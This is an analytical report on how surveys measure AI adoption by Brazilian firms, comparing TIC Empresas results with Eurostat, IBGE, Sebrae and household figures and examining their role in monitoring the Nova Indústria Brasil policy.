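The OECD puts privacy, data protection or security first among the obstacles, named by 44% of AI users. It links this concern to the use of customers' data and to Brazil's data protection law, in force since 2020. The next obstacle, named by 38%, was the difficulty of estimating the return on an investment in AI. More firms worried about the return in the G7 survey (62% in manufacturing and 56% in information and communication services), but those firms were relatively advanced users.

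Staff shortages seem to have been less pressing. Only 23% of the São Paulo users had hired people for AI roles, and 57% had not opened any such positions. The OECD infers that finding talent may not yet have been a significant problem because demand was so low. Most users (70%) said they used cloud computing without difficulty, although 45% had concerns about the stability of the network. All these answers date from before most businesses took an interest in generative AI, so they mainly concern older kinds of systems.

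The two leading obstacles are not necessarily the reasons why other firms do without AI, because firms that met an insurmountable obstacle are not among the users. Suppose 40 of 100 firms have nobody who could operate an AI system and none of them adopts one, while 10 of the other 60 do. A survey of the 10 users would find no shortage of skills, although that shortage stops 40 of the 90 non-users.

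The bias also works in the other direction, because firms notice some problems only after they start using AI. A manufacturer that feeds customer records into an AI system has to think about data protection, and one that has paid for the system wants to know whether it was worth the money. A firm that has never looked into AI has no reason to worry about either, and might answer that AI is not useful to it. Privacy could therefore rank high among users and low among non-users, even if the legal risk were the same for both.

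## How the figures compare with other surveys and serve Brazilian policy

The European Union offers the closest comparison for Brazil's 17%, because Cetic.br adapted its AI question from Eurostat's and both count firms with ten or more workers. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts AI use at 20% of EU businesses in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) lists national rates of 42% in Denmark, 38% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, with Poland at 8% and Romania at 5% near the bottom.

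In a chart in Cetic.br's 2025 book, Brazil's rate of AI use among enterprises falls between those of the Czech Republic (18%) and Italy (16%). Seventeen EU countries have higher rates and ten have lower ones, including Portugal (12%). The exact rank means little because France, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Italy and Croatia are all within two percentage points of Brazil.

According to Cyprus Mail, the EU rate was 8% in 2023 and 13% in 2024, while Brazil's was 13% in both years. Brazil went from five points above the EU in 2023 to three points below it two years later, although its own rate rose. Brazilian firms may have started early and then adopted AI more slowly. Or the survey may have overstated Brazilian use from the start, which could happen if AI users are more likely to respond or if managers count ordinary workflow software as AI.

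### The item that Eurostat added

The two lists of AI types differed slightly in 2025. Eurostat had added an item on generating pictures, video or sound, which 9% of EU firms reported. Cetic.br adds this item only in the 2026 edition of TIC Empresas.

It is tempting to subtract the 9% from the 20% and conclude that the comparable EU rate is 11%, well below Brazil's. That would be right only if none of the firms that generate images used any other type of AI. A firm that makes its advertisements with AI and also analyses customers' e-mails with it would still count as a user without the new item. The correct calculation is

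comparable rate = full rate − share of firms that report *only* the new item.

The published EU figures don't include that last share. It could be from 0% to 9%, so the comparable EU rate is between 11% and 20%, and Brazil could be ahead or behind.

Latvia's figures show that the simple subtraction can be far off. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, the Latvian statistical office, gives a rate of 18.5% for 2026 in its release *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Since 11.8% of firms use technologies that generate images, video or sound, subtracting them would leave 6.7%. But 13.8% of firms analyse text with AI, so the rate without the new item must be at least 13.8%. At most 4.7% of firms are therefore counted only because they generate images, video or sound with AI.

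Adding the new item to the list may also account for some of the EU's increase between 2024 and 2025, and it could raise Brazil's rate in the same way in 2026. Cetic.br could prevent confusion by publishing the 2026 rate both with and without the item.

Two further differences affect the comparison in opposite directions. Cetic.br counts firms without IT staff as non-users, which makes the Brazilian rate too low by comparison if European statistical offices ask every firm. Brazil's later interviews may raise its rate by comparison. Finland's survey describes the spring, whereas Cetic.br's interviews for 2025 continued until January 2026. The EU rate was rising by about half a percentage point a month, so a delay of a few months could raise a country's rate by a point or two.

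### European results for 2026

National statistical offices in Europe have begun to publish figures for 2026, before an EU-wide rate is available. The rates rose faster than Brazil's, which grew by four points in 2025. Finland's rose by 17 points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Germany's rose by 11 points to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Latvia's rose by six points.

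Brazil's figure for 2025 should not be ranked against these, but its overall rate is close enough to Latvia's to make the results by firm size worth comparing. In Latvia, 15% of small firms and 29% of medium ones used AI in 2026, compared with 15% and 32% in Brazil a year earlier. Only large firms differ clearly, at 63% in Latvia and 50% in Brazil.

The technologies behind these similar totals are quite different. About three-quarters of Latvian AI users use it to analyse text, compared with 38% in Brazil, where workflow automation is more common. Text analysis spread quickly in Brazil during 2025, so the extra year may explain part of the difference. But the Brazilian rate seems to depend more on automation, the type that respondents can interpret most loosely. This somewhat supports the suspicion that Brazil's early lead over the EU was partly due to how respondents interpreted the survey.

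Cetic.br also cites an OECD finding that 20.2% of firms in OECD countries used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. Many OECD members belong to the EU, so this figure provides little independent confirmation of Eurostat's 20%.

### Why other Brazilian figures are higher

The best-known Brazilian alternative to TIC Empresas is IBGE's half-yearly innovation survey, Pintec Semestral. Lopes and Bello (2025), in *From 2022 to 2024, percentage of industrial companies using Artificial Intelligence rises*, report that AI use among larger industrial firms rose from 16.9% in 2022 to 41.9% in 2024. Sebrae, the national support service for small businesses, found that eight in ten small-business owners had used AI at some point. Cetic.br's household survey also gives a higher figure than TIC Empresas.

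These surveys measure different things, as the table shows.

| Survey | Result | Population | Question | Respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC Empresas, 2025 | 17% | Firms with 10 or more workers in most business sectors | Does the company use any of seven types of AI? | Head of IT or equivalent |
| IBGE, 2024 | 41.9% | Mining and manufacturing firms with 100 or more workers | Does the firm use AI, as one of several advanced digital technologies? | The firm, on a form it fills in itself |
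| Sebrae | About 80% | Small-business owners | Has the owner ever used some AI? | The owner |
| Household survey, 2025 | 32%, half of them for work | Internet users | Has the person used generative AI? | The person |

#### Larger industrial firms

IBGE's survey covers a population of 10,167 firms, of which 41.9%, or about 4,260, use AI. These users equal less than 1% of the roughly 550,000 firms that TIC Empresas represents, so even if TIC Empresas had missed all of them, its national rate would be less than one percentage point too low. The two results can therefore both be correct.

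A fairer comparison uses firms of similar size. In 2024, TIC Empresas found AI in 38% of large firms and 29% of medium ones, across all sectors. IBGE's population includes large firms and the upper part of the medium group. If industrial firms resemble others of their size, the expected rate would be between 29% and 38%, which is 4 to 13 points below IBGE's figure. The comparison is inexact because TIC Empresas has no results for manufacturers by size.

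The collection method may explain some of the remaining gap. IBGE's launch slides describe a questionnaire that firms complete themselves. A manager filling in a form can ask colleagues in sales or engineering what they use, while a head of IT interviewed by telephone has to answer at once. IBGE warns that these statistics are still in a test phase. It produces them with the industrial development agency ABDI and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, according to IBGE's *Pesquisa de Inovação Semestral 2024*.

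The trends are harder to reconcile than the levels. IBGE's rate rose 25 points in two years. In TIC Empresas, the rate among large firms was already 41% in 2023 and did not rise in 2024, while the rate among medium firms rose five points. The São Paulo survey of early 2023 found a rate of 7%, or perhaps 11%, which is closer to IBGE's 2022 result than to the TIC Empresas figures.

Both surveys that concentrate on industry found little AI use in 2022 and early 2023, while TIC Empresas found a good deal among firms of similar size. The TIC Empresas list of seven AI types, which includes workflow automation, may have prompted managers to count older software as AI. As AI became a common topic, respondents to IBGE's survey may have begun to count such software too, along with new tools. This would explain why the gap was wide at first and then narrowed, but it is a guess, since IBGE's population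 and questionnaire also differ from Cetic.br's in other ways.

#### Owners and employees

Sebrae's figure measures whether people have used AI more than whether their companies use it. An owner who once asked a chatbot for an advertising slogan would count among the eight in ten, but might truthfully tell Cetic.br that the company does not use AI. Cetic.br would probably never ask this owner, because many small businesses have fewer than ten workers and many others have no IT specialist.

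The household survey shows how much AI use a question to the head of IT could miss. Half of 32%, or 16%, of internet users used generative AI for work in 2025. Cetic.br elsewhere equates 52% of internet users with 82 million people, which implies about 158 million users in total, so about 25 million Brazilians used it for work. Many of them work for the government, for very small firms or for themselves, so this number does not directly measure use in the firms in TIC Empresas.

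Still, even modest use among individuals can reach a large share of firms. Suppose that each worker in a firm of twelve has a 16% chance of using generative AI for work, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.84¹² ≈ 0.88.

Under these assumptions, nearly nine in ten such firms would have at least one user. The real share is probably much lower, because AI users are concentrated in certain occupations and firms. But asking whether *anybody* at the firm uses generative AI for work would very likely give a rate well above 17%. A head of IT's answers could leave out much of this use.

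A broader question produces a higher rate in Europe too. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small, medium and somewhat larger firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management means digital systems that help managers organise work or make staffing decisions, and only some of these systems involve AI. That 42% is more than twice Eurostat's rate for 2025. Another year of adoption probably explains some of the difference, but the definition is also much wider, and most users called their use limited and experimental.

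### Monitoring Nova Indústria Brasil

Brazilian industrial policy uses TIC Empresas for more than background information. Nova Indústria Brasil, which the government launched in 2024, has a target for the digitalisation of industry, and Cetic.br states that the survey's technology indicators serve to monitor it. A firm counts as digitalised if it uses at least three of these six technologies:

- cloud services
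- software for managing customers or business resources (CRM or ERP)
- Big Data
- robotics
- the Internet of Things, meaning devices connected to the internet
- AI

The 2025 distribution for firms in all the survey's sectors was as follows.

| Number of technologies | Firms (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 |
| 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 |

No firm in the sample used all six technologies. The last three rows add up to 19% of firms using three or more, compared with 17% in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Under simple random sampling, the margin of error on a change between 2024 and 2025 would be about 1.6 points, and unequal weights would widen it, so the two-point rise may be due to chance.

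Cetic.br gives the target as 90% of Brazilian industry, while others give 50% of industrial firms, possibly because the government changed it after the launch. The current share, 19%, is far below either. It is also an imperfect measure of progress because the published distribution includes shops, hotels and software companies. The share for manufacturers alone could be higher or lower. Cetic.br's launch slides show that manufacturers use AI and connected devices slightly less than the average firm, but they probably use more robots.

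Lopes and Bello report that 89.1% of the industrial firms in IBGE's survey used at least one advanced digital technology in 2024. This figure is not comparable with the policy's digitalisation target, because the policy requires three technologies and IBGE's survey leaves out industrial firms with fewer than 100 workers. The share is similarly high in TIC Empresas, where 86% of firms use at least one of the six technologies.

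A factory can adopt three technologies and barely change how it works. Among firms with connected devices, 90% use them for the security of their premises, in equipment such as alarms, smoke detectors and cameras. If any paid cloud service counts, a factory with cloud e-mail, an ERP package and a smart alarm would count as digitalised even if its production line had not changed in twenty years. Because the indicator records whether firms have technologies, a target based on it could encourage policies that promote buying technology over using it better.

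AI could have a large effect on this indicator. In 2025, 29% of firms used exactly two technologies, one short of the number needed to qualify. If all of them adopted AI or another technology on the list, the share of digitalised firms would rise from 19% to 48%. The wording of the AI question therefore matters for the policy. From 2026, a firm with cloud services and an ERP package could qualify just because its marketing staff generate pictures with AI, so a rise in digitalisation that year might partly reflect the new item.

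The survey asks only firms with IT staff about AI and Big Data, which has the opposite effect. A firm without IT staff cannot score on either technology, so it must use three of the other four to reach the threshold of three. For small manufacturers in particular, the indicator partly measures whether they have IT staff.

### The AI plans and the observatory

The link with Brazil's AI policies is less direct. The Brazilian AI Strategy dates from 2021, the year TIC Empresas first included questions about AI, so the survey provided no earlier adoption rate as a baseline. Several years of results were available for the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which runs from 2024 to 2028.

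In its policy discussion, Cetic.br describes the PBIA as a source of investment in AI research and development for universities and particular economic sectors. It also points to an online panel where the science ministry tracks the plan's actions. It describes TIC Empresas as part of the monitoring of Nova Indústria Brasil, but not of the PBIA.

The adoption rate could supplement a panel of actions, since a ministry can record that it has funded a programme without knowing whether more firms use AI as a result. But the national rate would be a poor test of the plan. Brazil's rate rose by four points in the PBIA's second year, while the EU's rose by six or seven without the PBIA. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare firms that received support with similar firms that did not, and TIC Empresas does not identify which firms received it.

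Cetic.br uses the results to recommend closer ties between companies and universities, policies that take firms' digital maturity into account, and putting coordination ahead of money alone. To support the last recommendation, it cites a mapping by the research-policy centre CGEE, which found 121 AI research centres in Brazil with overlapping work and little communication between them. These recommendations do not show that a ministry has based a decision on the data.

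The book's foreword describes Cetic.br's indicators as widely used to track how laws and policies are implemented, citing the 2025 laws on children's rights online and on personal devices in schools as examples. In this context it names the surveys of children and schools, not TIC Empresas.

NIC.br, which is also responsible for TIC Empresas, created the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Observatory (OBIA), a website with data and indicators on AI in Brazil, to inform public debate and policies for responsible AI use. OBIA makes such figures easier for officials and journalists to find. But if an adoption rate on OBIA matches one in the survey's own tables, that may simply be because both come from the same 4,174 interviews.
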